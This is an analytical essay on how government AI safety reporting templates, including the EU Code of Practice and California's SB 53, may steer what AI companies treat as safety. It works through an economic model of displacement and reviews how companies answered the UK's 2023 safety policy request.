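# How government reporting templates shape what AI companies treat as safety

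## What governments have asked AI companies to report

Since 2023, governments have asked the companies that build the most capable AI models to describe in writing what they do to keep those models safe. The requests began as voluntary pledges and questionnaires. The European Union and several US states have since turned parts of them into legal requirements. Most risk management schemes were still voluntary in February 2026, however, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

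Each request has headings for a company to write under, and the company can leave out anything that has no heading. A reporting template is any government or intergovernmental form, questionnaire, code or law that sets these headings. The risks a template names are its listed risks, and all others are unlisted for that template. If companies end up working on whatever they have to write about, the officials who draft the headings partly decide what the industry treats as safety. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and much depends on what the templates contain, whom they bind and who reads the answers.

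### Pledges and questionnaires

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself) and let outsiders report vulnerabilities. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what each model can and cannot do, prioritize research on societal risks, and apply AI to large public problems. The tests were to cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, and bias and discrimination. The commitments came with no form to fill in and no penalty, so they are a template only in a loose sense.

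The British request of that autumn was much closer to a form. Ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to outline their safety policies. The request had nine areas, which appear in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023):

- responsible capability scaling, meaning a plan for managing risk as models grow more capable
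- model evaluations and red teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave)
- model reporting and information sharing
- security controls, including for model weights
- a reporting structure for vulnerabilities
- identifiers of AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- controls and audits of training data

The UK government published links to policies from the same seven companies, with Google DeepMind responding for Google. It attached no penalty. In a press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, it described its accompanying paper on good practice as a point of reference, not policy that companies had to enact.

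None of the nine areas is a risk. The closest is capability scaling, under which a company would choose which risks to monitor and set them out in advance, along with whom it will notify and how dangerous a model would have to be before the company slows or stops work.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, worked the same way. Each signatory promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. It had to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and promise not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below them. A signatory that breaks its promise risks only embarrassment. The commitments did not specify which severe risks the thresholds should cover. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a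 survey by a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later. Twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025.

In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, opened the Hiroshima questionnaire on behalf of the G7. The idea was to check on a code of conduct with 11 actions that G7 governments had agreed in 2023. Its first version had 39 questions under seven headings:

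- risk identification and evaluation
- risk management and information security
- transparency reporting
- organisational governance and incident management
- content authentication and provenance
- research and investment in safety and societal risks
- advancing human and global interests

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is open to businesses that only deploy AI as well as those that develop it, so its respondents are a far more mixed group than the Seoul signatories. Answering is voluntary, with no penalty for declining, and the OECD publishes the completed reports online. The first round produced 25 reports, and version 2.0, from May 2026, is intended for an even wider range of organisations.

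### The EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds providers of these models whether they sign the Code or not. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply with the Act, though the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under Article 101 of the Act, providers can be fined up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

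For the most capable models, the safety chapter of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) contains ten commitments. A signatory writes a safety framework, identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each of them and decides whether they are acceptable. It applies safety and security measures, assigns responsibility for risks within the company, keeps records and reports serious incidents. It also sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, before putting the model on the market. Four risks are always on the list that a signatory must work through:

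- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons easier for malicious actors to obtain
- loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

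The Code calls these four the specified systemic risks. Signatories must also consider five broad types of risk set out in an appendix (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole). The appendix gives perhaps twenty examples, ranging from public mental health and non-discrimination to concentrated power and child sexual abuse material. The signatory judges which of these examples are systemic risks of its own model, and only those go on to full analysis. A company that wants to do the minimum can therefore tell which risks it must analyse fully and which are left to its own judgement.

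Incident reporting rules may require a company to report a harm that it never had to test for. Signatories have 15 days from learning that their model was involved to report serious harm to a person's mental or physical health, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious damage to property or the environment. The limit is ten days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

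Much of the Code commits signatories to doing safety work, whereas the earlier templates mostly asked companies to describe it. Evaluation teams need relevant expertise, enough computing power and enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most risks. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company searches and finds nobody qualified. Signatories also commit to giving adequate resources to the people responsible for systemic risks. They send the framework and the model report to the AI Office, but publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

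### SB 53 and its definition of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Most of SB 53's duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

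Such a company must publish a framework that covers ten topics. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists them: use of standards and best practices, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, review before deployment or extensive internal use, third-party assessment, updates to the framework, security of unreleased model weights, response to safety incidents, internal governance, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The company also publishes a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and their results.

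Nearly all of this hangs on the term "catastrophic risk". The statute defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The size is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do one of three things:

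- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Even then, a developer need not count harm from information that was already publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, harm from lawful activity of the federal government, or harm involving the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

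Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve harm from a single incident. A chatbot that worsened the mental health of a hundred thousand users, each in a separate conversation, would not qualify, however large the total harm. On a plain reading, the law's cyberattack clause also excludes a gang that directs a model through an attack on a power grid, because a human is supervising the model. The EU Code's cyber offence category covers that case, so the two lists differ in what they count as a cyber risk.

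Anyone can read the published frameworks and transparency reports, except for what a company redacts to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months, and these are exempt from the state's public records law. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish or transmit a required document, failing to report an incident, and making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A large developer also violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework.

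The law requires a state agency to recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Newer candidates

American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act adds little to the range of headings because amendments signed on 27 March 2026 brought it into line with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also gave rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's Department of Financial Services. The law firm Davis Polk says the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies have not yet been legally required to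 comply with it.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which California and New York do not. An auditor can compare a company's documents with its conduct, which readers of a published framework cannot do. Illinois also protects whistleblowers more strongly than California does, while New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

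The table below leaves out the commitments from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 because they are research promises and name no risks. Fortune (2026) reported two of them, both voluntary. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, companies promised to improve understanding of how people use AI in practice, as evidence for policy on jobs and other matters, and to evaluate models across languages and contexts. The commitments still show how much the choice of headings depends on the host, since none of the six main templates has a heading for testing in many languages.

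The United States has no federal disclosure standard. CSIS's think-tank comparison, *Toward a Federal Framework*, describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to models. The access is for testing, and the scheme does not specify headings for companies to report under. A bipartisan House draft from the same month would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and also override state laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On 2 December, panellists were still debating whether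 Congress should override state laws, according to Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

### Lists of practices and lists of risks

In the table, "yes" means a template includes the topic as a heading, a numbered commitment or an item on its list of risks. The EU column covers only the safety chapter, and the Hiroshima column covers the seven headings of the first version.

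| Matter | White House 2023 | UK 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Hiroshima 2025 | EU Code 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment or testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security of models | Yes | Yes | In passing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds for dangerous capability or risk | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Handling of safety incidents | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
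| Labels on AI-generated content | Yes | Yes | In passing | Yes | No | No |
| Research on AI risks | Yes | Yes | In passing | Yes | No | No |
| AI for public benefit | Yes | No | In passing | Yes | No | No |
| Controls on training data | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Resources for managing risk | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Risks from internal use | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| CBRN weapons | Test topic | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
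| Cyberattacks | Test topic | No | No | No | Yes | If unsupervised |
| Loss of control | Self-replication | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Violent or property crime by an unsupervised model | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Test topic | No | No | No | Example only | No |

Only the British request had a heading for training data, only the EU Code lists manipulation, and only SB 53 has headings for internal use and for crimes by unsupervised models. Only the Seoul commitments and the EU Code cover the resourcing of safety work. More notably, labels, research on risks and public benefit recur in the voluntary templates but are absent from the two with legal force.

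The law covers some of these things elsewhere (a separate article of the AI Act deals with labelling, for example), but a company that drafts its safety documents around the EU Code or SB 53 has no heading that prompts it to describe its research.

The British areas are all practices, while the specified systemic risks are all subjects, and the two kinds of list could steer a company differently. A heading such as "red teaming" names a method but leaves the subject open, so one company could satisfy it with tests for bioweapons knowledge and another with tests for racial bias. A list of practices may crowd out work that fits no recognised method, such as following how a product affects its users over several months. A list of subjects, with headings such as "harmful manipulation", lets companies choose their methods but is more likely to crowd out neighbouring subjects that it omits. The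 EU Code and SB 53 combine the two, prescribing practices and then tying most of them to named risks. If any templates redirect companies' work, these two are the most likely to.

Governments agree much more about practices than about risks. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six US state bills, the EU Code's safety chapter and the Seoul commitments. All nine involved a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. They differed on which risks to cover and how large a harm must be to count. The EU adds manipulation and rights violations to a core set of risks that the American bills share.

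### Words, disclosure and effort

The claim that templates shape what companies treat as safety can mean three things. The weakest version is that templates change the words companies use, as when a policy gains a section called "loss of control" because a regulator uses the phrase. A stronger version is that they change what companies disclose, so that outsiders learn of test results or procedures that would otherwise have stayed private. The strongest version, and the only one that bears directly on whether anyone is safer, is that they change where safety effort goes, meaning the staff, money, tests, research and safeguards that a company puts into reducing a risk.

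If a company signs the EU Code and adds a chapter on harmful manipulation to its next framework, it has changed its wording. If it then publishes the results of manipulation tests, it has also changed what it discloses, though it may have been running those tests for years. To show that the company changed its effort, a researcher would need evidence that it hired people, ran new tests or built safeguards when it otherwise would not have. To show displacement, where reporting on listed risks reduces effort on unlisted matters, the researcher would also need to know what happened to work on matters such as users' mental health.

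The wording of a company's report cannot show how much work the company does on a topic, partly because a policy team can rename existing work to match a new heading in an afternoon. Omissions are just as hard to interpret, since a company that stops writing about bias may have cut its bias team or may have found no place for the topic in the reporting template.

Companies may also influence what governments ask them to report. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already established frontier frameworks voluntarily, and CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. So when a company's document matches a government template, the government may have based the template on what the company was already doing.

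Legal force somewhat narrows the gap between what companies write about safety and what they do. A signatory that honours the EU Code has to spend money on evaluating the four specified risks, and a large developer in California can face a penalty for ignoring its own framework. But that penalty also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. Extra spending on the listed risks also doesn't show that companies spend less on unlisted ones, because the total budget may have grown.

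The records that would help most are mostly not public. They are in the full model reports that companies send to the AI Office and the internal-use summaries they send to the Office of Emergency Services. Even those might not settle the matter, because none of the six templates has a heading for how a company divides its safety spending among risks.

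## Why a list of risks could redirect effort, and why it might not

Anyone looking for displacement has to infer it from indirect signs, so it helps to know beforehand which ones to look for. Economists and sociologists studied the same problem long before AI companies had safety teams, mostly in schools, hospitals and ordinary firms, and their theories lead to quite different expectations.

### Rewarding one task out of two

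Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discussed a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The usual economic models could represent only the supporters' side, because the worker in them had a single task and a stronger incentive produced more work on it.

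In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. The worker decides how much effort to put into each, weighing the pay against the burden of the work. Rewarding a measured task affects an unmeasured one differently depending on whether work on the first makes the second harder or easier. If an hour of arithmetic drills leaves a teacher with less time and energy for essays, the tasks are substitutes, and a bonus for arithmetic reduces work on essays. If preparing one lesson makes the other easier, the tasks are complements, and the same bonus increases work on both.

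An AI company that fills in a reporting template is in a similar position. The government and other readers can see some of its work on the listed risks, but much less of its work on other risks. Work on a listed risk therefore gives the company an extra benefit, perhaps a better reputation or a smaller chance of a fine.

### A worked example

Suppose a company divides its effort between a listed risk, such as help with biological weapons, and an unlisted one. Under SB 53, harm to users' mental health would be an example. Call the two amounts of effort L and U. The company values each unit of either at v, whether or not anyone hears about it, and gets an extra b for each unit of L because it can report that work. Its payoff is:

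(v + b)L + vU − (L² + U²)/2 − kLU

Because of the squared terms, each unit of work costs more than the last, just as the tenth good evaluator is harder to hire than the first. The number k, between −1 and 1, is the degree to which the two tasks compete. One more unit of work on either risk raises the cost of the next unit on the other by k.

The company does best by increasing each kind of work until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in. Differentiating the payoff with respect to L, then with respect to U, and setting each result to zero gives two first-order conditions:

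v + b = L + kU

v = U + kL

The benefit of one more unit is on the left and its cost is on the right. The reward b appears only in the condition for L. It still affects U, because the other condition rearranges to U = v − kL, so every unit that the company adds to L takes k units away from U. When k is negative, it adds to U instead. Solving the two together gives:

L = v/(1 + k) + b/(1 − k²)

U = v/(1 + k) − kb/(1 − k²)

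Since 1 − k² is always positive here, a larger reward always raises L. Whether U falls or rises depends entirely on the sign of k. With v at 10, raising b from 0 to 5 has these effects:

| Relation between the tasks | L | U | Total | Unlisted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 6.7 → 13.3 | 6.7 → 3.3 | 13.3 → 16.7 | 50% → 20% |
| They are independent (k = 0) | 10 → 15 | 10 → 10 | 20 → 25 | 50% → 40% |
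| They help each other (k = −0.5) | 20 → 26.7 | 20 → 23.3 | 40 → 50 | 50% → 47% |

When the tasks compete, the reward causes displacement, doubling work on the listed risk and halving work on the unlisted one. It causes spillover when the tasks share staff and tools, raising work on the unlisted risk by a sixth.

Total effort rises in every row, so a company can truthfully announce that it is spending more on safety even when displacement is happening. The unlisted share also falls in every row, even where the amount of unlisted work grows. A decline in unlisted work's share of a company's tests or research papers is therefore weak evidence of displacement.

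A rise in unlisted work doesn't rule out displacement either. Suppose that k is 0.5 and that public alarm about AI doubles v to 20 in the same year that the reward begins. U then rises from 6.7 to 10, but without the reward it would have reached 13.3. Comparisons between companies can mislead in a similar way. A company that values safety work at 20 will do more listed and unlisted work than one that values it at 10. An observer who saw only that pattern might conclude that the two kinds of work support each other, when in both companies they compete.

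### What makes safety tasks compete

The theory does not determine the sign of k, which probably differs from one pair of risks to another. A test environment in which a model tries to break into a computer network is useful for studying both cyber offence and loss of control, so work on one risk should make work on the other easier. But a biologist who tests models for weapons knowledge contributes little to a study of emotional dependence on chatbots, and the two projects may need the same engineers.

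The value of k also depends on the time frame. In the weeks before a launch, the safety team and its computing power are more or less fixed, so an extra test for one risk means one fewer for another. Over a few years the company can hire more people, so k should move towards zero.

A fixed budget can make listed work displace unlisted work even when the two help each other. If management holds total effort at its old level of 40 in the case from the table's bottom row, the same reward raises L to 21.7 and lowers U to 18.3, because the company can add to the listed work only by taking from the rest. Whether a new reporting duty comes with new money may matter as much as whether the work overlaps.

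In the extreme case, effort is fully interchangeable between tasks, and any reward for one task draws all the effort to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom used the example of a contractor remodelling a house. The homeowner can check whether the job finished on time but cannot easily measure courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. They proved that if the unmeasured work is essential, the homeowner should pay a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality.

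They also worked out how strongly to reward a measurable task in less extreme cases. If measurement has no error, the best reward in the example above is the public benefit from a unit of L minus k times the public benefit from a unit of U, counting only benefits that the company doesn't already consider. With both benefits at 5, a government should set b at 2.5 when k is 0.5, and at 7.5 when k is −0.5. If k is 0.5 and the unlisted risk matters more than twice as much as the listed one, the government should offer no reward, however well it can measure the listed work.

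Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to someone else. An AI company could have one team for the listed risks and another, with a protected budget, for everything else. The two kinds of work would then not compete for the same people's time, although the teams would still compete for money when management set each year's budgets.

### Where the value and the reward come from

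Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that teachers would teach some higher skills without a bonus, and v plays the same role here. Part of v may come from commercial incentives. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for access to a safer one. That analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, for which v may depend more on what a company's leaders and staff care about.

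If v differs between the two risks, L and U start at different levels but still respond to the reward in the same way, until U reaches zero. With k at 0.5, a reward of 10 is enough to end a company's work on the unlisted risk if v is 10, and a reward of 5 is enough if v is 5. Displacement should therefore do the most damage in companies that already cared little about the unlisted risk.

As for the reward, *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction and deskilling as neglected AI risks, suggests that companies will probably prioritize risks covered by regulation, because breaking the law can bring fines or exclusion from a market. It proposes this as one of five likely influences and leaves testing to future work. Its examples of regulated risks are discrimination, hate speech and harmful content, none of which is a catastrophic risk under SB 53. A risk that one template omits can therefore carry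 a reward under another law, so b for the listed risk is the difference between the two rewards.

The EU Code and SB 53 also work partly by setting a minimum rather than rewarding each extra unit of work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models regulation as a minimum, but it represents all safety by a single number, so it cannot show effort moving from one risk to another. With two tasks, U equals v − kL however the company arrives at L, so a law that forces L from 6.7 up to 13.3 lowers U to 3.3, just as the reward did. A company already above the minimum has no reason to change. On this reasoning, a law that demands only what the leading companies already do should displace effort only among their weaker competitors, if at all.

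### When measurement changes what people value

The argument so far assumes that v stays the same when rewards change. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, gives reasons to doubt this. It examines how the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* changed American law schools by ranking them. Reactivity is their term for how people change their behaviour when someone evaluates, observes or measures them.

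Law schools moved money towards whatever counted in the ranking, for example by offering scholarships to applicants with high test scores. Careers staff spent more of their time finding out whether graduates had work, because employment rates counted too. Some schools also gamed the ranking. A school could place applicants with low scores in a part-time programme, whose students the ranking left out.

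Espeland and Sauder traced these changes to two mechanisms. The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy. A small and perhaps meaningless difference in rank leads good applicants to prefer one school, which makes that school better the following year. The second is commensuration, which means expressing different qualities on a common scale. A single number makes schools easy to compare and draws attention away from whatever it leaves out.

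A safety team that writes about the same four risks every year could change in a similar way. It might hire people who know those risks and teach newcomers that safety means managing them. In the worked example, that would lower v for the unlisted risk. With k at zero, a reward alone leaves U at 10, but if staff come to value the unlisted work at 7, U falls to 7. Displacement can then happen even when the tasks don't compete. A heading might also have the opposite effect, if it prompts a company to think about a harm it had ignored and its staff then notice related ones.

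The comparison with law schools is weak in one respect, because governments do not rank the companies that fill in their templates. Outside researchers do something closer to ranking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, gives companies' published frameworks percentage scores. But it is far from clear that an AI company with a poor score loses customers the way a law school loses applicants when it slips in the rankings. Reactivity is therefore likely to be weaker here, and to affect mainly the staff who write the documents and the experts who read them.

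### Changing the documents and leaving the work alone

The worked example assumes that a company earns its reward by doing more work on the listed risk. If a policy team can write a good answer without any new tests, the company can earn the reward through writing alone. Holmstrom and Milgrom allowed for performance measures that respond to the wrong activity, such as manipulating accounts, but sociologists have given this possibility much more attention.

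Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many departments, policies and procedures because law, public opinion or the professions treat them as proper. Having them makes an organisation look responsible and helps it attract support, whether or not they improve its work. But general rules often fit particular work badly, and close inspection would reveal the mismatch. So organisations keep their formal structure separate from their daily activity, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague, collect little information about results and make inspection ceremonial. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients" is one of the paper's examples.

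They expected it most where outsiders have trouble judging the product. Customers can inspect a car, but it is much harder to tell whether a school has educated somebody. Judging AI safety is more like judging a school. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that some of the work frontier AI needs, such as measuring and reducing its risks, may require methods that nobody has invented yet.

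*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an argument by Schuett, a governance researcher, that pausing development costs so much that companies have strong incentives to comply only superficially. Outsiders would struggle to detect this. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) finds that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. Large companies in general also report vaguely. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), the world's largest firms described almost all their reported measures against AI risks too thinly for a reader to tell which risk they addressed.

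None of this shows that AI companies do less than they write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a company with few public commitments may have stronger internal controls, and the reverse can also be true. Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud, either. They thought committed staff often make things work informally, behind a formal structure that would get in the way if anyone applied it strictly. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work inside companies, similarly holds that individual employees can use their discretion to turn a company's symbolic promises into real changes.

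Decoupling could even protect work on unlisted risks. If the policy team writes about whatever the government listed while the safety team continues the work it thinks most important, no reward reaches L, and both kinds of effort stay at 6.7. But the writing could take up the researchers' own time. If it adds 1 to the cost of every further unit of real work, L and U both drop to 6.0, so the template reduces safety effort even on the risks it lists.

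This creates an awkward choice for governments. Audits, such as the yearly ones that Illinois requires, make it harder for companies to earn the reward by writing alone, so they should increase work on the listed risks. But if listed and unlisted work compete, an audit that covers only the listed risks also makes it more likely that listed work will displace unlisted work. A template that nobody checks is unlikely to redirect much effort in either direction.

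### Why companies grow alike

Templates may also matter because of what they do to an industry as a whole. One of the observations behind the best-known theory on this, as Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* tells it, was that business students rushed into the bathrooms in colourful clothes before job interviews and came out in muted ones. DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000) asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They described three processes:

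- coercive: organisations respond to the same laws, or to pressure from others they depend on
- mimetic: organisations unsure of what works copy each other
- normative: members of the same professions bring the same training and standards wherever they work

All three plausibly apply to AI companies. The EU Code and SB 53 make the same demands of several developers. Nobody knows exactly what adequate safety work looks like, which encourages companies to copy each other. Safety researchers also move between companies, taking their ideas of good practice with them.

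Powell (2023), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture given forty years after the article, set out when to expect organisations to become similar. Fierce competition that selects strongly on performance can be enough to cause this. Without it, organisations in a well-structured field may still converge if they share a regulator, if success is ambiguous or if professionals certify the work. AI companies compete fiercely on what their models can do, but much less obviously on how well they manage rare disasters, so the theory fits their safety policies better than their products.

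However, companies that copy others do not necessarily become more alike. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, a study of how companies chose investment banks to advise them on acquisitions, found that uncertainty made them more likely to follow common practice, but not more likely to copy what had worked well for others. The study also suggests that imitation can produce variety, since companies may copy different examples. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, adds that DiMaggio and Powell never claimed that convergence matters more than divergence.

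*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a comparison in which published safety frameworks increasingly shared a broad structure but often differed in terminology and detail. Meyer and Rowan would have expected the similar structures, and they thought the practice behind such structures could vary widely.

When companies' safety work becomes more alike, how much attention unlisted risks lose depends on what the companies would otherwise have chosen to work on. Among ten companies with different ideas of what is dangerous, one may work on a risk that the other nine ignore, but if all ten organise their safety work around the same four headings, that risk may get no attention. Imitation can also bring attention to an unlisted risk, when a respected company publishes work on it and others follow.

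The theory does little to explain displacement itself, which Powell counted among its gaps. Because an older practice may have to go before a new one can take hold, he thought the field needed to explain how practices disappear as thoroughly as it explains how they spread.

### Lists as records of existing practice

In all of these accounts, companies respond to the government's list. But governments may instead base their lists on what companies already do. Officials drafting a template must decide which risks are serious and which tests are feasible, and the people who know most about both tend to work at the leading companies. Only the dates of the documents and the drafting history of the lists can show how much existing company practice shaped them.

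A template's list of risks and companies' priorities may also share a cause. The same outside researchers may advise both governments and companies, or an alarming incident may persuade both to take a risk seriously in the same month. Companies' effort on that risk would then rise just after the template appeared, but it would have risen without the template too.

This account explains the behaviour of leading companies better than that of the rest. A heading may describe what the largest developers did last year but require a smaller one to hire people and run new tests. The account also leaves out later effects. Suppose a company would have moved half its biologists' budget to a newer danger, but keeps it where it is because the law still lists biological weapons. The law has then displaced effort from the newer danger, even though an observer would see no change. This risk is greater where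 governments seldom revise the list.

### What each account predicts

Different accounts can be right for different companies or different risks. The wording of company documents is weak evidence for any one account, because it should come to resemble the template under nearly all of them. Effort on work the template doesn't list is better evidence, but it is the hardest to observe. The table shows what to expect under each account when a government introduces a new template.

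| Account | Words | Disclosure | Listed effort | Unlisted effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded tasks that compete (k above 0) | More about listed risks | More about listed risks | Rises | Falls |
| Rewarded tasks that help each other (k below 0) | More about listed risks | More about listed risks | Rises | Rises |
| Reactivity | Staff adopt the template's terms as their own | More of whatever readers compare, some of it gamed | Rises | Falls if staff stop valuing it, even when k is 0 |
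| Decoupling | Match the template | More documents, few results | Hardly changes | Hardly changes, or falls slightly if reporting uses researchers' time |
| Imitation | Grow alike across companies | Grows alike across companies | Grows alike, unless practice is decoupled | Depends on what the companies being copied do |
| Lists as records | Leading companies used them before the template | Little that is new from leading companies | No change at leading companies, possible rise at others | No change at leading companies unless the list becomes outdated |

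## How companies answered the 2023 requests

The British request of autumn 2023 was the first of these templates to work like a form, and the companies' answers are still public. No company faced a penalty for a poor answer, so the episode is a weak test of whether headings change how companies allocate money or staff. It is more useful for seeing how companies respond to a heading.

### Answers written before the marking scheme

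The government sent its letter in September, according to Google DeepMind (2023). Anthropic replied on 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. Six companies published their answers on 27 October, and a seventh, Inflection, joined late. Also on 27 October, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which broke the nine areas down into 42 practices.

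People soon judged the answers against the 42 practices. In a statement to the UK Parliament that November, a minister described the companies' policies as a response to the paper, although Anthropic had sent its answers three weeks before the paper appeared.

The practices probably didn't surprise the companies much. The UK government developed the paper with companies, academics and civil society. The government acknowledged in its press release that some developers already followed some of the practices, so the list was partly a record of what the industry was already doing.

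The government asked harder questions than the headings in its letter suggest. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) reprints the questions above the company's answers. Under capability scaling, the government asked when companies would consider it unsafe to keep deploying or developing a model. Under misuse, it asked for their response times and how they measured whether their monitoring worked.

### What the companies did with the headings

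Amazon named no conditions for stopping. It said that its Titan models added no safety risk beyond a baseline such as internet access, and that the field still needed a shared definition of "capability". It described content filters, automated abuse detection and a trust and safety team to address misuse, but gave no response times and no measure of how well these worked.

OpenAI (2023) objected to the word "scaling" and preferred another name for the policy it was drafting, because a model can become much more capable through better algorithms without becoming much larger. Under several other headings, OpenAI reported what it had done since signing the White House commitments in July.

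Meta (2023) relied more heavily on the White House commitments, repeating a passage about them under four of the nine headings. Most of its account of testing came from material it had already released with Llama 2. Its whole answer on monitoring misuse was "See response above", which referred to a section about how users can report faults. In that section, Meta also argued for releasing models openly, saying that thousands of outside contributors help find problems.

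Google DeepMind thought the government had asked about seven areas, but it covered all nine, merging vulnerabilities and misuse into one section. It then added a long section of its own called "AI for Good", about protein structures, weather forecasts and nuclear fusion. It also warned that AI evaluations are susceptible to Goodhart's law, the tendency of measures to stop being good measures once they become targets.

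The summit website hides much of this variety. UK Government's *Policy Updates* (2023) lists nine separate links for every company, even though Google DeepMind used a merged section and Meta gave a three-word answer.

Companies interpreted the heading on training data more loosely than any other. The government wanted to hear about controls that would find and remove data likely to make a model more dangerous. Meta wrote about privacy, saying it had left out websites known for holding a lot of personal information and had put each dataset through a privacy review. OpenAI listed its sources of data, said it filtered out hate speech, adult content and spam, and explained how website owners and artists could opt out. Neither company mentioned removing material because it might teach a model something dangerous. Google DeepMind came closer, with a dedicated team that reviewed the origin, content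 and licence of data before researchers could use it.

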